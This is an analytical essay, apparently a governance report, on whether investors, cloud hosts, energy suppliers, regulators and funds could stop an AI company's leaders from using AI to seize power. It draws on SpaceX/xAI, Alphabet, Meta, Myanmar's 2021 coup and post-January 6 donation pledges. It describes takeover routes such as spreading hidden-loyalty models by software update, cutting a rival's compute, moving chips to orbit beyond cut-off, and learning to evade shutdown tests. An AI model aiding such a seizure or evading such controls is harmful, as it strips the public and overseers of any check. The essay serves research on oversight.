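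SpaceX still needs outside money to grow. In the first nine months of 2026 it invested $48.1 billion, while its operations brought in $13.1 billion in cash, according to the German article *Anleger der SpaceX-Aktie besorgt*. It held $51.0 billion of net cash at the end of September and planned to invest $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter, according to the broker Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)*. If SpaceX kept investing that much each quarter and its operations kept bringing in about $9.6 billion, as they did in the third quarter, its net cash would fall by $25 billion to $30 billion a quarter and run out in about six months. The broker expects SpaceX to raise more money within that time.

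Lenders and shareholders could slow SpaceX's building programme by refusing to provide more money, but they could not stop the laboratory, because nearly all of this spending buys new capacity. If SpaceX cancelled its orders, its existing data centres would keep running and the company would take in more cash than it spent.

Nobody else can remove Musk. According to the prospectus, he was expected to hold 82.4% of the votes after the listing, enough to choose every director. Travis Kalanick had 16% at Uber. The stock exchange also exempts companies with a controlling shareholder from the rule that most directors must be independent, though SpaceX must keep an independent audit committee. The company's bylaws send some shareholder claims to arbitration, which would make it harder for a worried investor to use the early lawsuits that restrain founders in Delaware.

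### Alphabet

Alphabet's operations produced about $165 billion in cash in 2025, on revenue of about $403 billion. It invested $91 billion, so it could pay for its data centres with its own cash and have more than $70 billion left. No investor had to approve a funding round for Google DeepMind. The laboratory trains its Gemini models largely on TPUs, chips that Google designs and also supplies to Anthropic. Google builds the models into its search engine, phone software and office programs, so it could still reach billions of people if it lost every outside buyer of Gemini.

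Even so, Alphabet rents computing power from others when chips run short. Google reportedly pays SpaceX about $920 million a month for it, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*. That is about $11 billion a year, which is small compared with Alphabet's own investment. Losing the capacity would slow some work but would not threaten the laboratory.

Page and Brin, Alphabet's founders, control the company only when they vote together, and neither is its chief executive. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, holds a tiny share of the votes, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, reports to him. If either manager began to gather power, Page and Brin would have a great deal to lose and the votes to dismiss him. SpaceX and Meta lack this check because their chief executives hold the votes. The check would not work if Page and Brin were themselves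 trying to seize power.

### Meta

Meta took in about $201 billion in 2025, almost all from advertisers. It offers its AI assistant for free in its apps, so the laboratory needs no paying customers. Meta does need other companies' chips, because the chips it designs handle only part of its computing.

Meta has also let outsiders into its data centres, mainly as financiers. In October 2025, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl took 80% of a $27 billion venture to build a campus in Louisiana, which Meta leases. The funds own most of the site, but Meta designs and runs it, so their position is much like that of the company that owns Anthropic's leased chips. They could go to court if Meta stopped paying.

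Meta depends on advertising revenue, but its advertisers have less leverage over it than that suggests. In July 2020, more than 1,000 companies paused their advertising on Facebook over hate speech, yet Facebook's revenue still rose by 22% in that quarter compared with a year earlier. It had about ten million advertisers, most of them small businesses, and a shop that finds its customers through Instagram can't easily leave. By contrast, X lost about half of its advertising revenue under Musk because it depended on a few hundred big brands.

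Advertisers have even less hold over SpaceX, X's present owner. Semafor reports that X's advertising revenue fell by $595 million in 2024. SpaceX took in that much in less than four days of its third quarter of 2026.

### Which checks disappear

The next table covers the three companies together. The times are rough judgements.

| Outside body | What remains of its leverage | Time until a withdrawal would hurt |
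|---|---|---|
| Venture investors | Almost nothing | Never, unless the owner runs short of money |
| Independent cloud host | Almost nothing, since rented capacity is an extra | Minutes, for a small part of the work |
| Buyers of the model | Little, because the owner's products carry it | Months |
| Advertisers | Some at Alphabet and Meta, very little at SpaceX | Months |
| Lenders | Some, while the company is expanding | At the next loan |
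| Chip factories | Considerable | A year or more |
| Government customers | Considerable at SpaceX | Months, and the government suffers too |
| Electricity and gas suppliers | Great | Minutes to hours |
| Regulators and courts | Great on paper | Days for an emergency order, years for a lawsuit |

This should worry anyone who hopes that partners will deter a seizure of power, but some of the lost checks matter more than others. Investors and customers act too slowly to stop a quick attempt even at an independent laboratory, so a conglomerate gains little by being able to ignore them. Losing the independent compute host matters more, because it is the only partner that can stop an AI system in the middle of its work. In these companies, employees of the same chief executive run the data centres instead. An engineer at Google's data centres could still refuse an order or cut the power, but would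 have to disobey their employer to do so, whereas Amazon could order its engineers to switch off Anthropic.

The remaining outsiders are SpaceX's energy suppliers. Its large data centres, called Colossus, run mainly on gas turbines, so it has partly replaced the local electricity company with a natural gas supplier. A gas supplier knows nothing about what the computers are doing and would cut off the gas only if the police or a court told it to. It could then do so quickly, though batteries and any stored fuel would delay the effect.

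Opponents have sued over the turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, alleging that the company ran them without the required permits. SpaceX has since obtained permits, but it warned investors that a court could still stop it from using the turbines. Neighbours who object to the noise and fumes may therefore have more legal leverage over Musk's laboratory than any of its investors do.

SpaceX hopes to escape even this dependence by putting AI chips on solar-powered satellites, starting as early as 2028. Power companies could not switch the satellites off, and police could not enter them. Nobody has yet run a data centre in orbit, and SpaceX admits that the plan may fail. The satellites would still need radio links and licences.

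### Whether a conglomerate has more to lose

The opposite view is that size makes a company more cautious. A conglomerate has more customers to offend, more managers who would have to cooperate, and more regulators who can punish it, so its leaders would lose more if they tried to seize power and failed.

A failed attempt to seize power would certainly cost the people who control these companies more money than it would cost the leaders of laboratories that depend more on outsiders. At the share price of 20 October, the SpaceX shares that the prospectus listed for Musk were worth about $700 billion, not counting 1.3 billion shares that he still had to earn. Dario Amodei's stake in Anthropic, after subtracting what he had pledged to charity, was worth less than $4 billion at the offering price. Once an attempt is under way, the extra wealth adds little to the deterrent of prison. It should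 matter more to an opportunist who is still deciding and has a very comfortable life to protect.

A state can put pressure on one of an owner's companies by acting against another, as Brazil's Supreme Court did in August 2024. It froze Starlink's Brazilian accounts over alleged violations of the law by X, although SpaceX did not own X at the time and Musk was the only link between them. The court also blocked X. Starlink at first refused to enforce the block on its own network, then complied within days. Musk had treated the dispute as a matter of principle, but X gave in the following month, appointing a legal representative and paying its fines, and it was back online on 8 October.

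This is probably the best evidence that conglomerates have more to lose. But it comes from a dispute over content moderation, in a country where Musk had no thought of taking power. Freezing bank accounts might influence him less in a conflict where the government was fighting for its survival.

There is now less reason to hope that managers at Google would refuse to cooperate. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and Google let the contract lapse. In 2024 employees held sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google dismissed about 50 people and kept the contract. Managers in other divisions, such as advertising at Meta or rockets at SpaceX, may also know no more than a journalist does about what an internal AI model is doing.

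Regulators can hurt these companies in many ways, but most take years. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and won in August 2024, but in September 2025 the judge refused to make the company sell its Chrome browser. The Federal Trade Commission sued Meta in December 2020 to make it sell Instagram and WhatsApp, and lost in November 2025.

SpaceX is more exposed to regulators, because it needs permission for its everyday work. The Federal Aviation Administration licenses its launches, and the Federal Communications Commission licenses its radio frequencies. An agency could suspend a licence quickly, but this would affect the AI laboratory only through the company's income, since the laboratory doesn't need rockets to run models in Tennessee.

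A conglomerate also has more means of seizing power. An independent laboratory would have to sell a model with a hidden loyalty to ministries and companies one contract at a time, while Google or Meta could send one to billions of phones in a software update. Alphabet and SpaceX also rent computing power to Anthropic, a rival whose AI the government might need to defend itself. If the leaders of either company tried to take power, they could shut down much of Anthropic's computing power.

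### Musk's quarrel with the president in June 2025

Musk left his government post at the end of May 2025 and within days attacked President Trump's tax and spending bill. On 5 June, Trump wrote that the easiest way to save billions would be to end Musk's subsidies and government contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would begin to retire its Dragon spacecraft, the only American vehicle then regularly carrying astronauts to the International Space Station. He withdrew the threat that night, and about a week later said he regretted some of his posts.

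Tesla suffered the immediate damage, with the largest one-day loss of value in its history, according to Dotan and Newcomer (2025), in *Secret SpaceX Projections Show Growing Starlink Business Will Insulate Musk's Space Company*. SpaceX had no public share price. Its confidential accounts suggested that it could survive the loss of launch contracts better than people assumed, because Starlink was growing faster than the launch business.

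Trump still had leverage. Federal agencies provided about a fifth of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, or about $3.7 billion, and the government can end most such contracts at any time. But he could not use that leverage without harming the government. SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy national-security launches that year, and all five American crew and cargo missions to the space station. The Wall Street Journal reported in July that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts after the quarrel and concluded that the military and NASA could not do without most of them.

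The government went on to buy more. In July 2025, less than six weeks after the threats, the Pentagon gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, alongside similar ones for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A year later SpaceX reported new multi-year government contracts worth more than $6 billion, according to the broker XTB. That quarter's contracts came mostly from two Space Force awards for satellite networks, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

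The government's share of SpaceX's revenue has nevertheless fallen. It was probably 16.6% in the third quarter of 2026, compared with about 20% a year earlier, according to Dir.bg's *Anthropic измести правителството на САЩ като най-голям клиент на SpaceX*. SpaceX identifies the customer only by a letter, so this is an informed guess. If it is right, the government paid about $2.4 billion in that quarter, more than twice as much as a year before:

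0.166 × 14.58 ≈ 2.4, against 0.20 × 5.59 ≈ 1.1 (in billions of dollars).

SpaceX is therefore becoming less dependent on the government, even as the government buys more from it. The company warned in its prospectus that it might prioritise launches for its own orbital data centres over government work.

During the quarrel both men made threats that would have hurt their own side, and neither carried them out. Mutual dependence restrained them in a dispute about a budget and wounded pride. A seizure of power would have much higher stakes, and dependence could then work against the government. Officials who suspected Musk of planning one would have to consider that his company launches their satellites and carries some of their military communications. In 2022 he refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships.

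The government could still act against SpaceX. The company launches many of its rockets from military bases in Florida and California, which the armed forces could close to it, and its data centres are in the United States. A president facing an open revolt would surely accept a gap in launches. Acting earlier, while the evidence was still doubtful, would be harder, because it could deprive the military of its main route to orbit for years.

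### Independent laboratories are copying part of the model

CNA reports that Anthropic says it is moving from a cloud-only model towards leasing dedicated data centres and chips directly. The company names its dependence on Amazon, Google and Microsoft as a risk because they are its investors, suppliers, distributors and competitors, with interests that "may not be fully aligned" with its own.

So far this has changed whom Anthropic rents from more than it has reduced its need to rent. The new landlords are smaller, and one that serves only Anthropic would find it much harder than Amazon would to survive losing the contract.

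OpenAI is going in the same direction. In October 2025 it announced a plan with Broadcom to install ten gigawatts of chips of OpenAI's own design by the end of 2029. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar had suggested discouraging AI companies from designing their own chips. OpenAI's chips would make it less dependent on Nvidia, but no less dependent on chip factories or hosts. It arranges for others to build its Stargate sites, such as the one in Abilene, Texas, which Crusoe built and Oracle operates.

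SpaceX has come to rely more on an outsider, Anthropic, which rents computing capacity from it. Anthropic was not yet a tenant when SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, but by the third quarter it provided a third of SpaceX's revenue. Tenants have little leverage over a company that wants the capacity for itself, but SpaceX expects to add ten gigawatts in 2027. Hargreaves Lansdown calls that "a massive ask" and puts the cost of each gigawatt at roughly $30 billion to $50 billion. Musk would need tenants or lenders to pay for it.

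The two groups still differ most in their finances. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a source of income comparable to Google's advertising business or Starlink, and both have promised to spend far more than they have. If lenders refused to finance new data centres, Alphabet could pay for many of its own from its yearly income, while OpenAI would have to stop building.

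## Myanmar's 2021 coup, the January 6 riot and whether companies act together

A laboratory could probably survive losing any one partner, so several would usually have to leave at about the same time to stop it from seizing power. No AI company's partners have yet faced that decision, but other companies had to respond to attacks on constitutional rule in two countries in early 2021. Rioters stormed the US Capitol on 6 January to stop Congress from confirming the result of the presidential election, and on 1 February the army in Myanmar overthrew the elected government.

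### How four companies left Myanmar

Many foreign companies were doing business in Myanmar at the time of the coup, some in partnership with the army or the state. Four of the best known eventually left.

| Company | Business | Announced its exit | Left | Months after the coup | Who took over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telenor (Norway) | Mobile network | 8 July 2021 | 25 March 2022 | 14 | M1 Group of Lebanon, with a local majority owner |
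| TotalEnergies (France) | Yadana gas field | 21 January 2022 | 20 July 2022 | 18 | Its partners, including the state oil company |
| Kirin (Japan) | Myanmar Brewery | 14 February 2022 | 23 January 2023 | 24 | Its army-owned partner |
| Chevron (United States) | Yadana gas field | January 2022 | 1 April 2024 | 38 | Its partners, including the state oil company |

Kirin's partner in the brewery was an army-owned conglomerate. From February 2021 Kirin considered ways to end the partnership, according to Kirin Holdings' *Basic Agreement on Myanmar Brewery Limited Share Transfer* (2022). It eventually sold its 51% stake back to the brewery for about $160 million, according to Food Business MEA's *Kirin Holdings completes sale of 51% stake for US$160m to Myanmar Brewery*. The sale left the conglomerate as the only owner. Kirin had paid $560 million for its shares in 2015, and the brewery had 80%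 of the market, according to inside.beer's *Myanmar*. The army therefore got full control of the country's biggest brewery with the brewery's own money, for less than a third of what Kirin had invested.

Telenor agreed to sell its network to M1 for $105 million, according to Light Reading's *Telenor bids final farewell to Myanmar*. Telenor said the authorities approved the sale only on condition that M1 found a local majority owner. M1 chose Shwe Byain Phyu, which was to own 80% of the buyer. Telenor said it had refused to install equipment for intercepting calls. The campaign group Justice For Myanmar replied that the sale would give the junta that technology anyway, along with the records of more than 18 million users, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceWar.

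The army was already obtaining some of those records before Telenor left. Customers are suing the company in Norway, and SOMO's *Myanmar customers sue Telenor for sharing private data with military* reports that the subsidiary is known to have handed over data on the users of at least 1,253 phone numbers. Telenor says it had no real choice, Hallam (2026) reported in *Telenor faces lawsuit for giving Myanmar junta customer data*.

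### What reached the army from the gas field

The army's most valuable foreign partners were in natural gas. Gas projects brought the junta more than $1 billion a year, its largest source of foreign currency, according to Human Rights Watch (2022). TotalEnergies operated the offshore Yadana field and held a 31.24% stake. Chevron held 28.26%, the Thai state-linked company PTTEP 25.5%, and the Myanma Oil and Gas Enterprise (MOGE), which the junta controlled, 15%.

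TotalEnergies (2022) said it could not stop the payments, because PTTEP's parent company, PTT, bought the exported gas and made most of them directly. It had asked the French authorities about sanctions that would divert the payments into blocked accounts while the gas kept flowing, but found no way to do this. Shutting the field would have hurt bystanders, since its gas helped provide about half of the electricity in Yangon, the largest city. So TotalEnergies gave six months' notice and left without compensation, and the remaining partners divided its share under the contract.

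Chevron increased its stake to 41.1% in this way while preparing to leave. In February 2023 it agreed to sell to a Canadian company, MTI Energy, but it still held the stake that November, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Chevron struggles to exit Myanmar after nearly 2 years* (2023). The sale never happened. The last two partners divided Chevron's share as well, as Adams (2024), in *Chevron exits Yadana gas project off Myanmar, redistributes interest*, reported. MOGE's share of the field rose accordingly:

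15% → 21.8% after TotalEnergies left → 15 ÷ (15 + 25.5) ≈ 37% after Chevron left.

Two Western companies left over the army's abuses, and the state company's share of their gas field more than doubled. The junta reported $800 million from gas exports between April and July 2022, while TotalEnergies was leaving, according to Reuters' *Myanmar Earns $800M from April-July Gas Exports* (2022). Gas was still one of the junta's most important sources of income in 2026, according to Progressive Voice's *Urgent Action Required to Sever the Junta’s Financial Lifeline* (2026).

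The withdrawals may still have reduced the army's income. Finance Uncovered's *Companies registered in UK's overseas territories generating huge revenues* reports that gas production fell after the international companies left, and that the junta's earnings from the pipeline companies have probably suffered. It also reports that the Yadana pipeline company suspended its dividends, including MOGE's, while TotalEnergies was its largest shareholder. A partner may have done more to limit the army's income by staying and blocking payments than by leaving and giving up its share.

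The Myanmar case is weak evidence of how fast partners could stop a coup, because the army was already in power when they had to decide. It is more useful for showing what happens to a company's assets when it leaves. A cloud host that cuts off a laboratory keeps its servers, so the laboratory can no longer use them. But if a financier abandons leased chips in someone else's building, the chips keep running, much as the gas wells did after TotalEnergies left.

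### Donations after the Capitol riot

Hours after the riot, 139 Republican members of the House and eight Republican senators voted against certifying the election result. Large companies donate to members of Congress through political action committees, or PACs, and many faced demands to stop giving to these 147 objectors. CNN asked 280 of America's 500 largest companies what they would do. All 280 had PACs that had previously given to objectors. *Can Stakeholders Mobilize Businesses for the Protection of Democracy?* (Li and DiSalvo, 2022, American Political Science Review) compares the companies' answers with donation records for the first nine months of 2021.

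| Response | Companies | What the donation records show |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped giving to Objectors | 36 | Nearly all kept the pledge through September |
| Paused all federal donations | 87 | As a group, avoided Objectors until the end of March, then resumed |
| Announced no change, or did not answer | 157 | Made no pledge to keep |

Many of the 87 had promised only a pause, so they had not necessarily broken their word. A company that named the people it objected to was much more likely to stick to its position than one that announced a general review, and its staff and customers could check whether it had kept its promise.

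Those staff and customers seem to have influenced which companies made the stricter pledge. Li and DiSalvo report in the study's appendix that Democrats made up, on average, about 65% of employees who donated to politicians at the 36 companies, compared with about 52% at the companies that made no pledge. About nine in ten Democratic voters saw the riot as a threat to democracy, but only one in four Republicans did, so the companies' stakeholders disagreed about the same event.

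Companies had little to lose by making a pledge except goodwill in Congress, because federal law lets a PAC give a candidate at most $10,000 over a two-year election cycle. Still, more than half made no pledge. The Objectors stood to lose little too. Li and DiSalvo estimate that the 36 pledges would cost the average Objector $47,875 over the cycle, which is what a campaign usually spends to win about 409 votes. Objectors came to rely more on small donors and conservative industries, which may have replaced the lost money.

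The penalty weakened further in later elections. *Contributions as Usual*, a study of several election cycles, finds that donations to the House Objectors fell sharply and then partly recovered. Some companies that had said nothing in public also cut their donations, so the 157 probably include some that acted quietly. Companies in the public eye held back more, and large government contractors held back less. Amazon, Google and Microsoft belong to both groups.

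The pledges may have had more effect as a message than as a loss of money. The number of pledges reportedly influenced Senate Republican leader Mitch McConnell's decision to denounce Trump. A few months later, McConnell told companies to stay out of politics but keep donating.

### Why companies that want to act may still wait

A partner's willingness to act is one of the five conditions for deterrence, and it depends on what the partner expects other partners to do. Two problems can keep a company from acting even if it wants a coup to fail.

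Free riding is the temptation to let other companies bear the cost of leaving, since everyone benefits if a coup fails, including companies that kept trading. The assurance problem is the fear of leaving alone, losing the business and achieving nothing.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two combine. A laboratory has ten equally important partners, and its attempt to seize power fails only if at least six leave. Each partner gains 100 if the attempt fails, whether or not it left. A partner that leaves loses 20 in business if the attempt fails, or 60 if it succeeds, because the new rulers punish partners that left.

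| How many of the other nine leave | Result for a partner that leaves | Result for a partner that stays |
|---|---|---|
| Four or fewer | −60 | 0 |
| Five | 80 | 0 |
| Six or more | 80 | 100 |

The partner does better by leaving only if exactly five others leave, because only then does its departure decide the outcome. If six or more others leave, it does better by staying and benefiting from their departure, which is free riding. If four or fewer do, it would lose money by leaving and not change the outcome.

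Free riding disappears if staying also costs partners money. If a partner that served the plotters to the end loses 50 in fines, lawsuits and customers when the attempt fails, the 100 in the last row becomes 50, which is less than 80. Each partner now wants to leave if at least five others do, and to stay otherwise. Either all ten leave or none does, and in both cases no partner would gain by switching alone.

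Which of the two happens depends on what the partners expect one another to do, and it can change even if their opinion of the plotters does not. If each believes that every other partner has an independent 40% chance of leaving, the chance that at least five of the nine leave is about 27%, and leaving is worse than staying by about 28 on average. If each believes that the others have a 60% chance of leaving, the chance that at least five leave is about 73%, and leaving is better by about 19 on average. Leaving and staying are equally good when each believes that the others have about a 51% chance of leaving.

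Plotters can therefore keep a host without persuading it that their cause is just, as long as they convince it that the other hosts are staying. Singh's plotters use the same method on soldiers when they announce a victory on the radio.

Rivals make leaving harder still by taking over the business. If newcomers replaced a third of the partners that left, nine of the ten would have to leave for the laboratory to end up with six fewer partners. PTTEP took over as operator of Yadana, and in 2026 OpenAI agreed to work for the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's refusal. A company that hosts AI models is harder to replace than Yadana's previous operator or Anthropic, as long as specialised chips are scarce.

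### Agreeing on what counts as a violation

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, applied this reasoning to rulers and citizens. In his model, a ruler faces two groups of citizens and needs the support of at least one. If he violates the rights of either group and both resist, he loses power. If only one resists, he stays in power and that group ends up worse off for resisting. A ruler can therefore stay in power by taking from one group and sharing the proceeds with the other, which then has little reason to resist.

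Even without bribes, the groups may fail to act because they disagree about which rights matter. One group may see the closing of a newspaper as an outrage, while the other sees it as a reasonable punishment for lying. Weingast argues that citizens can check a ruler only when they agree closely enough on what counts as a violation to resist together. He calls limits on a ruler self-enforcing when the ruler expects that resistance and so has an interest in obeying them. A constitution can help by publicly defining in advance which acts call for resistance.

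American companies had no such agreement in January 2021, and an AI company's partners might not have one either. If the AI company's chief executive dismissed the outside evaluators, one host could see a step towards a coup while another saw a dispute over trade secrets. The company's leaders could also favour one host, for example by moving work to it on generous terms while ignoring another's questions.

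### Hosts that lose with the laboratory

Cloud hosts have one advantage over ten separate partners or 280 donors because there are fewer of them. Suppose the invented numbers stay the same, including the penalty for staying, but the laboratory has three hosts and its attempt fails if two of them leave. Each host should then leave if it thinks that each of the others has more than about a 26% chance of leaving, compared with 51% for the ten partners. The threshold is lower because a host needs only one of the other two to join it.

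But these hosts also depend on the laboratories. Business Today reported estimates by the investment bank Jefferies of how much of the three big hosts' business came from OpenAI and Anthropic together.

| Host | Share of cloud revenue, second quarter of 2026 | Share of orders not yet fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About 45% of Google Cloud Platform | 40% |
| Microsoft | About 25% of Azure | 30–40% |
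| Amazon | About 6% of Amazon Web Services | 45–50% |

Jefferies expected Amazon's share of revenue to reach 12% to 18% in the third quarter. These are an outsider's estimates, and a host that dropped one laboratory would keep the other as a customer. Still, the three hosts have built data centres for orders they would lose if the laboratories collapsed.

That makes a failed coup less attractive to a host. The laboratory would probably not survive the attempt, so the host would lose its customer whether it had opposed the coup or done nothing. If this loss cuts each host's gain from a failed coup from 100 to 40, the chance at which a host should leave rises from 26% to about 47%. In this example, shared losses cancel most of the benefit of having few hosts.

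Alphabet's gain from stopping the coup could instead be much more than 100. It earns far more from advertising than from renting computers, and it might lose all its advertising revenue under a dictator who ran a rival AI company. Its revenue from the laboratories would discourage it from intervening, but mostly before an attempt was open, when the lost sales would be certain and the danger only suspected.

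The hosts are also Anthropic's investors, suppliers, resellers and rivals, which makes it harder for them to trust each other. If Google warned that Anthropic had become dangerous, Amazon could reasonably wonder whether Google had seen something alarming or wanted Anthropic's customers. Asking Google directly would carry the risk that lawyers see in any joint refusal to deal between competitors.

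### A ruling that everyone can see

A court or government could give partners the common signal they lack. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, describe how this could work even if the court had no police. In their model, two buyers trade with the same seller, who will behave well only if both would boycott him for cheating. Each buyer has a private idea of what cheating is, so neither knows when the other will boycott. A public body solves this by announcing which acts count as a breach. In medieval Iceland, an official called the Law Speaker did this, and ordinary people enforced the rules.

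The buyers will follow such a body only if its rulings protect each of them often enough to make an occasional costly boycott worthwhile. Hadfield and Weingast conclude that the rulings must be public, clear and stable, and based on reasoning that is independent of anyone's interests. In the example with ten partners, a ruling would be enough if it raised each partner's estimate of how likely the others are to act from 40% to 60%, even if it forced no one.

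Recent signals have fallen well short of this. The European Union sanctioned MOGE on 21 February 2022, more than a year after the coup, and included a licence that seemed to let departing companies hand their shares to MOGE. In 2026 two American courts reached opposite conclusions about the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic. A president who had used the same power to punish a critic would also find it harder to convince hosts that his next order was impartial.

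During an open revolt, a government order to the hosts would be a much clearer signal. But plotters might already control the officials who could give the order, and during the long preparation before an attempt, nobody has the job of declaring that a company's conduct has become a breach. A court or agency with that job would need the power to hear evidence in secret and rule within days.

### Clauses that take effect by themselves

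Partners could also decide in advance when to act. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points to stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices move by a preset amount, so nobody has to decide in a panic. A contract could likewise require a host to suspend service if a court found that the laboratory's leaders had broken certain laws, or if the laboratory removed its outside evaluators without giving a reason.

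A right to suspend would protect the host from a claim for damages but leave it free to wait for the other partners. An obligation to suspend would let them predict what the host will do, but only if they can read the contract, and most of these contracts are secret. If five of the ten partners in the example had published such obligations, each of the other five would do better by leaving, whatever the remaining four chose.

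When TotalEnergies left Myanmar, a badly designed contract clause on departing partners gave part of its share to the junta's company. Human Rights Watch recommended that departing companies put their shares in trust instead. An AI contract would need similar care in deciding who gets leased chips, customer data and copies of a model when a supplier leaves.

An automatic clause could cut off hospitals and banks that use the models after a false alarm, and whoever controls the trigger could use it against an honest company. Competing hosts that drafted the same clause together would risk a lawsuit, so a regulator would probably have to require it. Rosenbacke and colleagues would consider a power to stop a system unproven until somebody had used or tested it. A host could test a cut-off on a small part of a laboratory's capacity, but the laboratory would have to agree, and it might use the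 test to learn how to get around a cut-off.

### Funds that own shares in every company

Index funds and other very large investors hold shares in nearly every listed company, so they should have less incentive to free ride than a single host does. If Amazon lost money by cutting off a laboratory but saved the rest of the economy by doing so, such a fund would still gain a lot overall. It could press Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet to act, and assure each that it was pressing the others too.

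In October 2021 Human Rights Watch (2021) wrote to several dozen investment firms that held shares in companies doing business with Myanmar's junta, warning them of legal, financial and reputational risks. Three months later TotalEnergies listed shareholders among those who had called on it to stop payments to the junta. It left the country, so the pressure may have had some effect, but PTTEP stayed and the payments continued. A fund can more easily persuade a company to sell its share of a business than make the business stop.

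Funds would be too slow to help during an attempt that lasted a month, because they usually work through private meetings and annual votes. They also see no more of a laboratory's internal work than other shareholders do. A fund manager that asked three competing hosts to drop the same customer could expect a lawsuit. In November 2024, for example, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their stakes in competing coal companies to reduce the supply of coal. BlackRock might also hesitate because it has been in talks to invest in OpenAI.

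A fund could more safely ask each host, before any suspicion exists, whether it has the right to suspend a laboratory, who would decide, and whether it has ever practised a suspension. The fund could back the question with its votes at Amazon and Microsoft, where no founder holds a majority, but Page and Brin could ignore it at Alphabet because together they hold most of the votes.
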